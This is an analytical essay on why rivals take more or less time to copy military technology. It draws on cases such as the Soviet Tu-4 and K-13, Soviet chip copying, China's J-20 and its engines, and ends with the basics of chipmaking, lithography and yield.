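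Commercial origin speeds a technology's spread mainly by lowering its cost. Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, argues that adoption is slower when a technology costs more per unit and has fewer commercial applications. Civilian customers help pay for development, and cheap equipment lets more armed forces experiment. Railways are Horowitz's main example. Companies built them to carry goods, so many countries soon had dense networks, and none could keep a lasting military advantage in the railways themselves.

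Even when a technology is sold commercially, a military can still have to reorganise a great deal to use it. By the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly. Other armies then had to reorganise to catch up. Well-funded militaries can face this obstacle too. Horowitz describes the US Air Force, whose leaders were mostly fighter pilots, as relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft.

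Organisational capital is hard to measure in advance, so an observer can too easily conclude that an armed force lacked it because the force failed to adopt an innovation. Horowitz used terrorist groups' age as a sign of their flexibility, but Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, that size would be a better sign. The theory also does not explain why a state would want an innovation.

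In 2018 Horowitz thought military AI would spread quickly if armed forces could use algorithms much like those that companies were developing. He thought the leaders would keep their advantage for longer if the most important uses came from military research, or if the computing power cost too much for most countries.

### Being first and using it widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar distinction to whole economies. Innovation capacity is a state's ability to produce inventions that are new to the world. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread inventions across its economy and put them to productive use. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that assessments of national power focus too much on innovation and so overrate China, because it has been better at inventing than at spreading what it invents.

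The Nene jet engine shows that a country can invent a technology and then use it less than a rival does. According to Grace's Guide's *Rolls-Royce Engines*, only two British aircraft, the Sea Hawk and the Attacker, used it widely, because British designers mostly chose the Avon instead. By 1950, Soviet factories were building more than 200 MiG-15s a month, with engines based on the Nene. Secrecy can make this problem worse by keeping an invention from the leader's own industry as well as from rivals, as happened with GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography.

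Ding's argument is about long-run economic growth. Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that it applied less to military power, where a focus on innovation might be justified. A country can gain a great deal from a few atomic bombs without spreading the technology through its economy.

### Why the comparison is hard

We can't tell from the cases so far how much time secrecy adds, because governments choose what to keep secret. A British minister told Parliament that the Nene went on the open list once its development had reached a stage that justified doing so (Hansard, 1948). By 1946 Rolls-Royce was already working on much more powerful engines. Britain was therefore selling a technology it expected to surpass, while guarding newer ones that rivals would probably have taken longer to match even without secrecy. Similarly, in Yotov's (2025) game-theoretic model, leaders are more likely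 to block the transfer of a technology with both civilian and military uses when the follower starts further behind.

Suppose rivals take three years to copy an easy technology and 15 to copy a hard one, and secrecy adds one year to either. If governments sell all the easy technologies and classify all the hard ones, rivals will copy the technologies on sale in three years and the secret ones in 16. Secrecy will seem to add 13 years when it adds only one.

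The bias can also run the other way. A government may classify an idea because rivals could easily copy it once they knew of it. If many secrets are like this, their lags will be short whenever rivals discover them, and secrecy will look less useful than it is.

Schmid tried to avoid some of these problems by using a much larger sample. He compared 2,112 military inventions with more than 15,000 civilian ones, all patented between 2006 and 2010 by the same 35 organisations, and counted how often later patents cited each. After he adjusted for differences such as the breadth of the invention, the military patents received about 3 per cent fewer citations, a gap that could be due to chance. Outside the United States the gap was about 10 per cent, which was still not statistically significant.

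Schmid's result is evidence that military origin alone does little to slow the spread of ideas. It is much weaker evidence about secrecy, because published patents are not secret, so the sample leaves out the inventions that governments guarded most closely. Schmid suggests that military research may also produce an unusual number of inventions with many uses, which would offset the barriers to sharing it.

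A fairer test would follow one technology and one rival as access changed. The Nene comes closest, because the Soviet Union went from having no Nenes to owning 25. Low estimated that the engines saved the Soviets two years, but this depends on a guess about how quickly Soviet engineers would have progressed without them.

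## When is having the object enough to copy it?

Having the object helps a copier most when it leaves little else to find out, and objects differ greatly in how much they leave. The Soviet Union had Nene engines to take apart and copied the engine in less than three years. Other rivals have examined an advanced product closely and still needed decades to match it.

### Three kinds of object

Some objects reveal their design but not how to make them. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999. Russia and China examined it extensively, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, yet stealth still spread very slowly. A wreck shows the aircraft's shape and materials, but the copier still has to work out the manufacturing process by experiment, including how to avoid tiny faults, such as a few loose fasteners, that can make the aircraft visible to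 radar.

A copier can take some objects apart and rebuild them with methods it already has. It still has to measure the parts, identify the materials, find suppliers and make the assembled product work. But the original designers have already chosen the layout and shown that it works, and the copier can check each new part against the original. A copier with only documents can't make that check, even if they are as detailed as the papers Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union.

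Having a program or a living culture is enough to copy it exactly at little cost. Anyone with a computer can duplicate a program in minutes, and a laboratory with a live sample of a bacterium can grow more. The copier does not need to know how the original works, but does have to learn how to use the copy and, if it wants a better version, how to change it. The same is true of an AI model's weights.

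One product can combine these kinds. The Soviet SM-4 copied an American minicomputer. Soviet engineers had to rebuild the hardware, but their copy was so faithful that it ran Unix and a wide range of stolen programs, according to TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing*.

### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The B-29 was the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. The United States refused Stalin's three requests for B-29s. In 1944, three of the bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union, then neutral in the war with Japan, kept the aircraft. In June 1945, Stalin cancelled a bomber that Andrei Tupolev was designing and ordered him to produce an exact copy of the B-29 within two years.

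To build the Tu-4, a copy of the B-29, Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, grounded another for reference and kept a third flying. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* reports that the team analysed and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings. More than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations worked on the copy.

Soviet engineers could not copy the B-29 exactly. Its aluminium skin was normally a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet plants worked in metric sizes and could not make that sheet. Tupolev instead used sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), engineers had to work out how strong each aluminium part needed to be before they could choose a slightly thicker or thinner piece. They also had to find out what the American materials were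 made of and adapt Soviet manufacturing methods to produce them. The Soviet copy, the Tu-4, still weighed only about 1 per cent more than the B-29.

Tupolev gave the Tu-4 Soviet cannon and Soviet engines instead of copying the B-29's. The engines descended from American designs built under licence. Soviet industry could not make the large tyres, so agents bought them as war surplus in the West. But the engineer Ivan Toropov copied the B-29's electronic system for aiming its guns by remote control, a task Western observers had thought was beyond Soviet ability.

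Stalin's demand for an exact copy made engineering sense, because changing one part could force changes to many others. The team also copied details that did not matter, such as a repair patch on the fuselage, so that the secret police could not accuse them of ignoring Stalin's order.

The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, 23 months after the order. Early aircraft had trouble with propellers, landing gear and overheating engines, and the bomber became fully operational only in 1948 and 1949. The Soviet Union built almost 850 of them.

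Boeing had developed the original about as quickly. It flew the first B-29 in September 1942, about two years after the US Army ordered prototypes, and the bomber entered combat in June 1944. Having the aircraft therefore did not make Soviet engineers faster than Boeing's, although the first Tu-4 came off a production line and the first B-29 was a prototype. The better comparison is with what Soviet industry could have done without a B-29 to copy. Tupolev's own bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation and bombing equipment, so copying probably saved time, but it's hard to say how much.

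### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder is an American missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. The US Navy deployed it on its carriers in July 1956. Taiwanese pilots first used it in combat in September 1958, against Chinese fighters. One missile stuck in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. Others fell on Chinese territory.

China agreed to share what it had recovered, and in November the Soviet government ordered a copy, the K-13. Toropov, who had copied the B-29's gun system, led the design. The K-13 was first launched in March 1959 and went into mass production in February 1960, according to Missilery.info. Mass production began 17 months after the combat over China and less than four years after the Sidewinder reached American carriers. An improved version officially entered service in 1962.

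The Sidewinder was much easier to copy than a bomber. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, explains that the missile's designers kept it simple. They made it no larger than an existing five-inch rocket and mostly used or modified equipment the Navy already had. Soviet engineers were also developing their own missiles, so they already had many of the necessary skills.

Soviet engineers struggled most with the parts whose manufacturing methods they could not learn from the recovered missiles. Soviet industry could not make the same rocket fuel and had to use an inferior substitute. The heat-seeking head, which used a lead sulphide detector, was the hardest to copy. Two institutes developed competing versions, and only one succeeded.

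Western engineers who later examined captured K-13s found that they could swap parts between the K-13 and the Sidewinder and either combination would still work. The missiles' combat performance is harder to compare. Missilery.info credits the K-13 with shooting down 16 aircraft in 46 launches over Vietnam in 1966, a success rate of about 35 per cent. Young puts the Sidewinder's success rate there at roughly 10 to 15 per cent by late 1968. The two sides had different targets and tactics, and air forces often overstate their successes, so these figures do not show that the copy was better. Indian and Iraqi pilots had much poorer results with the K-13.

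The Soviets may have had more than the recovered missiles to work from. Smithsonian magazine's *Sidewinder* says that they used stolen plans and copied even the part numbers. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on information about the missile, but the known Soviet accounts credit the Chinese find. If the plans helped too, engineers with only the object would have needed longer than the 17 months to copy it.

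### Soviet copies of American chips

In the early 1960s Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor expert, returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits sold in the United States. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, put the chip under his microscope and told his engineers to copy it. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes this account from *Chip War*, Chris Miller's history of the industry.

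Copying remained common for decades. In the 1980s, engineers at Zelenograd, the closed city where the Soviet Union developed chips, wanted to pursue their own design, but their superiors told them to copy an American chip instead (Asia Times, 2022). According to Unearned Wisdom, a website that summarises Miller's book, Soviet chipmaking machinery even used inches to reproduce American designs more closely. Tupolev, by contrast, had adapted the B-29 to metric sheet metal.

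A microscope shows the pattern of an early chip, but not how pure the chemicals were, how hot the furnace was or how the factory kept dust out. Soviet engineers who copied a design therefore still had to work out most of the manufacturing process. They often did, but by then American firms had moved on to better chips.

Computers had the same problem. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) describes how the Soviet Union and six allies agreed in January 1970 to build a family of computers based on integrated circuits. They modelled it on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. IBM announced a successor in June 1970, and the first copies appeared only in 1972. Copying such a popular machine still made sense because it gave the Soviet bloc access to a large stock of existing software.

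Big Think quotes Miller telling Freethink that the Soviets "succeeded in copying, but copying left them behind the curve". He also pointed out that the American industry had a huge civilian market to pay for research and skilled partners in Europe and Japan, while the Soviets had neither. Big Think adds that the CIA arranged for many of the chips the Soviets obtained to be faulty. Copying was therefore only one possible cause of the Soviet lag, and Zelenograd's own designs might have done no better.

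### The moving target

A copier aims at a product that the leader may replace before the copy is ready. Suppose the copier gets a new product on the day of its release and needs *c* years to reproduce it. If the leader brings out a new generation every *g* years, the copier finishes

*c*/*g*

generations behind. If it takes *d* years to obtain the product and start work, it finishes (*d* + *c*)/*g* generations behind.

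For the Sidewinder, *d* + *c* was about 3.6 years, from July 1956 to February 1960. American pilots were still using the original model over Vietnam in 1965. If a generation lasted about nine years, the K-13 was 0.4 generations behind when production began, so it was still fairly up to date.

The same delay matters much more for chips. If a new generation arrives every two years and copying takes four, the copy is two generations behind. If each generation also doubles the number of components on a chip, the leader's newest chip has four times as many components as the copy. If copying takes six years, it has eight times as many.

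Starting again with the leader's newest product does not close the gap. As long as *c* and *g* stay the same, each copy is *c*/*g* generations behind when it appears. A copier that works on one product at a time will fall almost 2*c*/*g* generations behind before its next copy is ready. Having several teams start at different times keeps the gap from growing, but it costs more. To catch up, the copier has to copy faster, skip a generation or design something better itself.

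The formula assumes steady progress, but progress in bombers was not steady when the Tu-4 appeared. Boeing's B-47 jet bomber first flew in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4. American losses of B-29s in the Korean War reinforced the Soviet view that the Tu-4 was obsolete. An old design can still be useful, though. The Tu-4 dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test in October 1951, and it could have reached Chicago or New York on a one-way flight.

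A leader can try to make copies less valuable by shortening *g*. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (Ward and MacGregor, 2022), a study of Chinese weapons development, advises the US Defense Department to build for the short term and favour designs it can easily adapt. But the leader then has to pay for new generations more often, and shorter generations help only if each one is a real improvement.

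### What copiers learn

An important objection to the moving-target argument is that teams learn by copying. A team that has copied one product may copy the next more quickly, or learn enough to design its own. Ward and MacGregor regard China's use of foreign technology as a genuine kind of innovation, though they think the difficulty of copying advanced systems limits it.

The Tu-4 is good evidence for the objection. To build it, Soviet factories had to learn to make new materials, electronics and instruments, and both Smithsonian magazine and Air & Space Forces Magazine credit the project with modernising the whole aviation industry. Tupolev's team then developed the design into the Tu-85, a much larger propeller bomber with nearly twice the range. They flew it in January 1951, but the government cancelled it after two prototypes. Their Tu-16, a jet bomber that was not a copy of the B-29,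 entered service in 1954.

Soviet engineers also learned from the K-13. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer of the Soviet design bureau Vympel, compared the Sidewinder to a university course in building missiles. The Sidewinder had a small wheel on each rear fin, which the air spun so that it acted as a gyroscope and stopped the missile rolling. Designers of later light missiles often used the same idea. The Soviet Union kept improving the K-13, but the Americans kept improving the Sidewinder too. An upgraded K-13 passed its tests in 1973 and was roughly as good as a Sidewinder from around 1970. By 1976 the United States was producing a Sidewinder that could hit an aircraft from the front, which no K-13 could do.

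It's hard to separate what Soviet engineers learned from building the Tu-4 from what they already knew. The Soviet Union had led the world in building large bombers in the 1930s, and Tupolev was an experienced designer. Later Soviet bombers might have been good without the B-29, though perhaps not as soon.

Other Soviet industries learned less from foreign technology. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a Cold War report on American export controls, finds that the areas that imported the most foreign technology had a poor record of learning from it. Importing advanced technology had not visibly improved the country's ability to innovate, and in some cases had reduced it. The report attributes the poor record to the same political and economic problems that had made those areas fall behind.

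What the engineers did next may partly explain the difference. To build the Tu-4, Soviet factories had to make almost everything themselves, and Tupolev's team returned to original design soon afterwards. At Zelenograd, officials told engineers to drop their own work and make another copy, which gave them practice in manufacturing but little in deciding what to make.

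## Why do complex weapon systems take rivals so long to match?

Soviet engineers copied the B-29 and the Sidewinder within about two years of starting work, but Russia and China took far longer to field stealth fighters after examining the wrecked F-117. The main reason seems to be systems integration. The parts of a stealth aircraft depend on one another so closely that a rival can get most of them right and still build an aircraft that fails.

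Lockheed gave the F-117 flat, angled surfaces that deflected radar but made it very hard to fly. Kelly Johnson, the company's most celebrated designer, believed it would never fly. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), the plane could not even taxi in a straight line without software that constantly corrected the controls. That software drew on more than twenty years of work by dozens of people. A rival who copied the plane's shape from a wreck would still have to write software to control it.

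Small parts can also interact in unexpected ways. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli gives the example of a perfectly made component that corrodes because of the metal next to it.

### The arithmetic of getting everything right

Suppose a copier has to make *N* critical choices and gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of getting them all right is

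*p*^*N*

If the copier gets each choice right 95 per cent of the time, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting all of 10 choices right, but only a 0.6 per cent chance with 100. To have an even chance with 100 choices, it would need to get each one right 99.3 per cent of the time.

Real copiers can test their work and correct it. With 100 choices, the copier in this example makes five mistakes on average. If engineers can check each choice separately, 100 checks will find all the mistakes. But if they can test only the finished product, and a failure gives no clue to its cause, any of about 75 million sets of five choices might be to blame. The number of parts therefore matters less than whether engineers can trace a failure to the part that caused it.

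### Rivkin's model

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, modelled this problem for firms copying a competitor's business strategy. A strategy in the model consists of *N* choices, and the contribution of each depends on that choice and on *K* of the others. Performance is the average of the contributions:

*V* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_*N*) / *N*

The model assigns each contribution a random value, and assigns a new one whenever the firm changes a choice that affects it. With ten choices, one mistake changes one contribution if *K* is 0, five on average if *K* is 4, and all ten if *K* is 9. When *K* is 9, a copier who gets nine choices right will on average do little better than one who guesses.

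The model also shows why a copier can't easily recover from mistakes. A firm that makes one change at a time and keeps only those that help soon reaches a strategy that no single change can improve. A much better strategy may exist, but reaching it would mean changing several things at once. Trying every combination is impractical when *N* is large, since 100 yes-or-no choices allow about 10^30 combinations. Rivkin left scarce resources out of the model, so its results suggest that interdependence alone can protect a leader whose strategy rivals can see.

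Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, compared a rival trying to copy a strategy with the strategy's owner trying to repeat it elsewhere. Both can reproduce a simple strategy, and both struggle with a very intricate one, so the owner's advantage is greatest at moderate complexity. Simple arithmetic gives a similar pattern. Suppose the owner gets each choice right 99 per cent of the time and the rival 90 per cent. With one choice, they do almost equally well. With 20 choices, the owner has an 82 per cent chance of getting them all right and the rival 12 per cent. With 500, the owner's chance is below 1 per cent and the rival's is practically zero.

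Weapon designers have an advantage over the firms in Rivkin's model because they can learn a good deal from physics about which changes will help. They can also limit interactions by dividing a product into modules with standard connections, though this makes the product easier for rivals to copy.

Copying only some of a rival's parts can also have unpredictable effects. Balachandran and Clement (2025), in *When mimicry leads to divergence*, argue that the effects are harder to predict when a copied component interacts differently with the rest of the copier's system than it did with the rival's. Andrea Gilli similarly argues that a part designed for an American aircraft may cause unexpected problems in a Chinese one.

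### Has complexity outweighed espionage?

Gilli and Gilli argue that the best weapons have become harder to copy since the late nineteenth century, despite globalisation and cyber espionage, because weapons have become much more complex. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that followers have an advantage, because they can use the leader's research without paying for it and avoid the leader's mistakes. Some thought that globalisation and cyber espionage had made copying even easier.

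A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software has grown faster, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018) describes 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively low error rate. At that rate, the F-22's software would contain about 10,000 defects.

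The number of pairs of parts that could be incompatible grows with the square of the number of parts. This is slower than the exponential growth some writers describe, but still very fast. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion, though most of these pairs never interact.

The more complex a weapon is, the more absorptive capacity a rival needs to copy it, and much of that capacity is now specific to weapons. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering excellent aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Military engines now require machine tools more precise than any commercial firm needs. The Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought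 suitable machines from a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan. The propellers had been hard to copy largely because the Soviet Union lacked equipment that the right supplier could provide.

Gilli and Gilli also argue that the necessary knowledge has become more tacit and is spread among more people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A single spy or defector can therefore pass on much less of what the organisation knows.

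Japan's history fits the argument. In 1905 Japan's fleet was mostly British-built, but by the 1920s the country could build warships as good as any navy's. In the 1980s and 1990s, when it was a leader in high technology and had American help, Japan developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16. The F-2 was no better than the F-16 of the time and cost at least twice as much, partly because Japan built fewer than a hundred.

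### Dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli study in detail Germany's response to the British battleship *Dreadnought* and China's attempt to match the American F-22 fighter. They chose these cases because the usual view implies that China should have had the easier task.

| | Germany and *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's version enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's answer enters service | 1909 | 2017 |
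| Follower's economic growth | 88 per cent (1890–1916) | 3,092 per cent (1991–2017) |
| Follower's military spending | Doubled (1890–1916) | Rose about tenfold (1991–2017) |
| Access to the leader's technology | Limited, and often unused | Stolen designs, a crashed F-117 and foreign engineers |
| Gilli and Gilli's verdict | Equal or better by 1916 | Still inferior in 2019 |

*Dreadnought* had heavy guns of a single size, steam turbines instead of piston engines, and equipment for aiming at long range. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its navy, did not want larger ships because their cost endangered his political support. The navy ignored intelligence about *Dreadnought* and obstructed German research on turbines.

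Even so, German firms were making modern turbines by 1910 or 1911. Six-inch German armour was about as effective as eight-inch British armour, and German aiming equipment did about as well in tests as a leading British system. In the figures Gilli and Gilli use for the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets. Historians' counts differ, and hit rates also depend on training, range and visibility.

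Gilli and Gilli put Germany's lag at three to five years. But the German battleships of 1909 still had piston engines, and the first with turbines entered service in 1912, so one could also call it six years.

China began work on a fighter comparable to the F-22 in the late 1990s. Hackers entered the Pentagon's servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also recruited engineers from Western aerospace companies and learned from Russia how to build the Su-27, an older fighter. Gilli and Gilli judge China's stealth fighter, the J-20, inferior to the F-22 because its rear, sides and small forward wings make it easier to detect, its engines were too weak, and its software and sensors were probably less advanced.

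Gilli and Gilli also find that copying saved China little time or money. China's J-20 and the American F-22 each took about twenty years from the start of the programme to entry into service. A J-20 cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22. They describe this as a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but the figures imply 16 to 30 per cent. Neither range includes savings on research, where stolen designs should help most.

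Even the United States would have found it expensive to build the F-22 again. It stopped production in 2011, and a 2017 study estimated that restarting would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 more aircraft. This fits Rivkin's finding that very intricate things are hard for their owners to reproduce too.

### How much do the two cases prove?

The evidence about the J-20 is much weaker than the evidence about German battleships. The British and German fleets fought each other, whereas outsiders have had to judge the J-20 from photographs, anonymous sources and Chinese media reports. Gilli and Gilli had so little information about its sensors that they relied instead on reports of trouble with its flight-control software. They warned in 2018 that observers can tell little about an aircraft's quality from its shape, apart from obvious design mistakes.

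Apart from the difference in complexity, China may have taken longer than Germany partly because it started further behind. Germany was new to building battleships, but it had world-class steel and chemical industries, which Gilli and Gilli credit for its armour and shells. In the late 1990s, China could build only old Soviet types of combat aircraft.

Another problem is that complexity slows the leader as well as the follower. Britain designed and built *Dreadnought* in about two years, so Germany took longer to match the ship than Britain had taken to produce it. China took about as long to develop the J-20 as the United States took to develop the F-22. Relative to the leader's development time, China was no slower to copy than Germany. But the number of years matters more than this ratio to a government that wants to know how long its lead will last.

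Comparing jet engines from different periods is fairer than comparing a battleship with an aircraft. The Soviet Union was mass-producing copies of the Nene less than three years after receiving the first engines. China worked for decades on modern fighter engines, with foreign examples to study, and was still struggling in 2019. This difference supports Gilli and Gilli's argument, although Soviet engineers in 1946 may have been closer to the leader's level than Chinese engineers were in the 1980s.

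### What the critics said

Horowitz and the researcher Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article in the same journal, in an exchange titled *Correspondence* (2019). Robert Farley, a scholar of military affairs, pointed out in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) that, if the Gillis are right, the advantage of being first may be growing, and many theories about how rising powers overtake established ones would need revision.

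One objection is that *Dreadnought* was unusually easy to match because it recombined existing parts. Navies already had heavy guns, turbines and armour, so a rival that saw the new combination could assemble its own. If so, Germany's success shows little about how easy it was to copy a truly new technology in 1906. But Gilli and Gilli could reply that this supports their argument, since they think early innovations were often simple ideas that others could grasp and repeat. The F-22 also combined existing technologies, including stealth and powerful computers, but making them work together was the hard part.

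Farley also objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that being second may be of little use, because a stealth aircraft competes directly with enemy radar. A small flaw can reveal the aircraft, and radar keeps improving, so the last improvements are the most valuable as well as the most expensive.

That argument is strongest for a duel between two stealth fighters. A country may need only an aircraft that is good enough for its own plans, or a different kind of weapon. Gady made a similar point to the Gillis, noting that an anti-ship missile costs about $1 million or less and an American aircraft carrier more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepted that countermeasures are often much cheaper, but replied that China was also buying carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently did not think missiles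 were enough. The Gillis added in The Diplomat that the J-20 had no gun for close combat, which suggested that China was trying to compete with American fighters on their own terms.

Kazianis (2026), in *China’s J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don’t Have To Beat US Military*, makes the case for "good enough" with an equation from 1916. It assumes that a force's strength is

*quality* × *number*²

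If a force's strength is the quality of its aircraft times the square of their number, a side outnumbered three to one needs aircraft nine times as good to match its enemy. This formula applies when every aircraft can find and shoot at every enemy, which stealth is meant to prevent. If the fighting consists of separate duels, strength is quality times number, and the smaller side needs aircraft only three times as good.

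### Why engines are so hard to match

Chinese fighters still lag most clearly in their engines. Parts of a modern fighter engine spin very fast in extremely hot gas, so small flaws can matter, such as a variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a spinning part, an impurity in a turbine blade, or a slightly wrong cooling hole. A rival can measure a finished blade, but that doesn't show how the factory cast it. Some faults appear only after many hours of running, so each round of testing and correction is slow.

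More money may not help a country match a rival's weapon much sooner when its engineers cannot trace a failure. China had access to Rolls-Royce engines in the 1970s and began its own work on modern fighter engines in the 1980s. Chinese engines in its version of the Su-27 at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for those in the Russian aircraft. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. In 2015, the WS-15, the engine it planned for the J-20, exploded in a ground test, and three years later engineers reportedly still had not found the main cause of its problems.

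The J-20 therefore used Russian engines and then the WS-10, an older Chinese design. Even at the 2018 Zhuhai air show, where China displays its best aircraft, three of the four J-20s had Russian engines. A version with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021 (Li, 2026, *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S*). China has since largely ended its dependence on Russia.

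China has been slower to bring the WS-15 engine into service. A prototype of the J-20A, an upgraded J-20, reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. But the J-20As that rehearsed at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s, according to *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026). Newdick says it is unclear how many aircraft have the WS-15, and suggests that the engine may have problems or that China may consider the latest WS-10 good enough.

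The most powerful WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, close to the F-22 engine's 35,000 or so. But the F-22 can also supercruise, which means flying faster than sound for long periods without burning extra fuel in its exhaust. A commentator on Chinese state television said that the J-20's domestic engines allow this too, although Newdick describes it as something the WS-15 is supposed to provide. If a matching aircraft must have an engine like the F-22's in regular service, China's replication lag has passed 21 years and may not be over.

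### Chinese fighters since 2019

China has done better at producing stealth fighters in quantity. It has an estimated 500 J-20s, while the United States built only 187 F-22s (Balestrieri 2026, *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*). This comparison leaves out the F-35, which the United States has bought in much larger numbers. Balestrieri also thinks Chinese pilots are less capable than American ones, and China last fought a war in 1979.

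Production on this scale suggests that China was not stuck. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that it could not catch up quickly or cheaply by copying, not that it would fail. But the flaws they described in 2019 had less lasting effect than a reader might have expected. Bronk (2026), in *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats*, concludes that by 2025 Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance than it had in 2020. He expects about 1,000 J-20s to be in service by 2030, according to Defence Security Asia's *China’s 1,000-Strong J-20 Fleet by 2030 Could End U.S. Air Dominance*.

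China has also built stealth aircraft for other purposes. The J-20S, the world's only two-seat stealth fighter, carries a second officer who can direct drones. The smaller J-35 has taken off from the carrier *Fujian* using an electromagnetic catapult, making China the second country with a carrier-based stealth fighter. China's earlier carrier fighter, the J-15, was a copy of a Russian aircraft and could carry only half its fuel or half its missiles when taking off from a ship's ramp. The catapult removes much of that limit, which partly compensates for weaker engines.

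In December 2024, China began testing two advanced tailless combat aircraft, which observers call the J-36 and J-50. FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon thinks both are at an early stage but could be operational by 2035. The United States chose Boeing in March 2025 to build its next fighter, the F-47. Photographs of the Chinese aircraft do not show who is ahead, because they reveal almost nothing about engines, sensors or software. The United States had also secretly flown an experimental aircraft for its programme by 2020. If China fields one of these designs at about the same time as the F-47, it will have caught up by developing its own aircraft, using skills it acquired partly by building the J-20.

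## Why has state money not closed the gap in leading-edge chips?

China has put far more money into computer chips than into fighter engines. Its main national chip fund, the Big Fund, raised about 140 billion yuan in 2014, 200 billion in 2019 and 340 billion in 2024, a total of roughly $100 billion. Local governments and state banks have added more. Yet in late 2026 the best Chinese factories still cannot print transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, as densely as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did in 2020.

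### From quartz to a finished chip

Chipmaking starts with quartz, which suppliers purify, melt and form into cylinders of very pure silicon (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). They slice the cylinders into thin wafers, and a chip factory then builds transistors and wiring on each wafer, layer by layer. For a typical layer, the factory deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist, prints a pattern on the resist with light, and etches away the film that the pattern leaves exposed. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months. Other plants then cut the wafer into chips, which they package and test.

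The printing step, lithography, limits how small the pattern can be. Half the distance between neighbouring lines can be no less than

*R* = *kλ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. With *k* at 0.28, *R* is 40 nanometres, so the lines are 80 nanometres apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML's standard EUV machines can print lines about 26 nanometres apart.

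A factory without EUV can still make finer lines by multi-patterning. It prints a line, coats the line's sides with a thin film and removes the original, which leaves two lines where there was one. Doing this again leaves four. Each round adds deposition and etching steps, and more chances for the layers to be misaligned.

EUV machines are hard to build because air and glass absorb EUV light. ASML's machine works in a vacuum, where a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors direct it to the wafer, but each reflects only about 70 per cent of it, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. The source therefore has to be very powerful, or each wafer takes too long to expose.

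### Yield, volume and customers

Owning the machines doesn't guarantee that the chips will work. The share that do is called the yield. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a chip with an area of *A* square centimetres has a yield of about

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

When defects rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per square centimetre, the yield falls from 87 to 50 per cent for a phone chip of 1.4 square centimetres, and from 45 to under 2 per cent for an AI chip of eight square centimetres. Manufacturers can still use some large chips by switching off the faulty parts.

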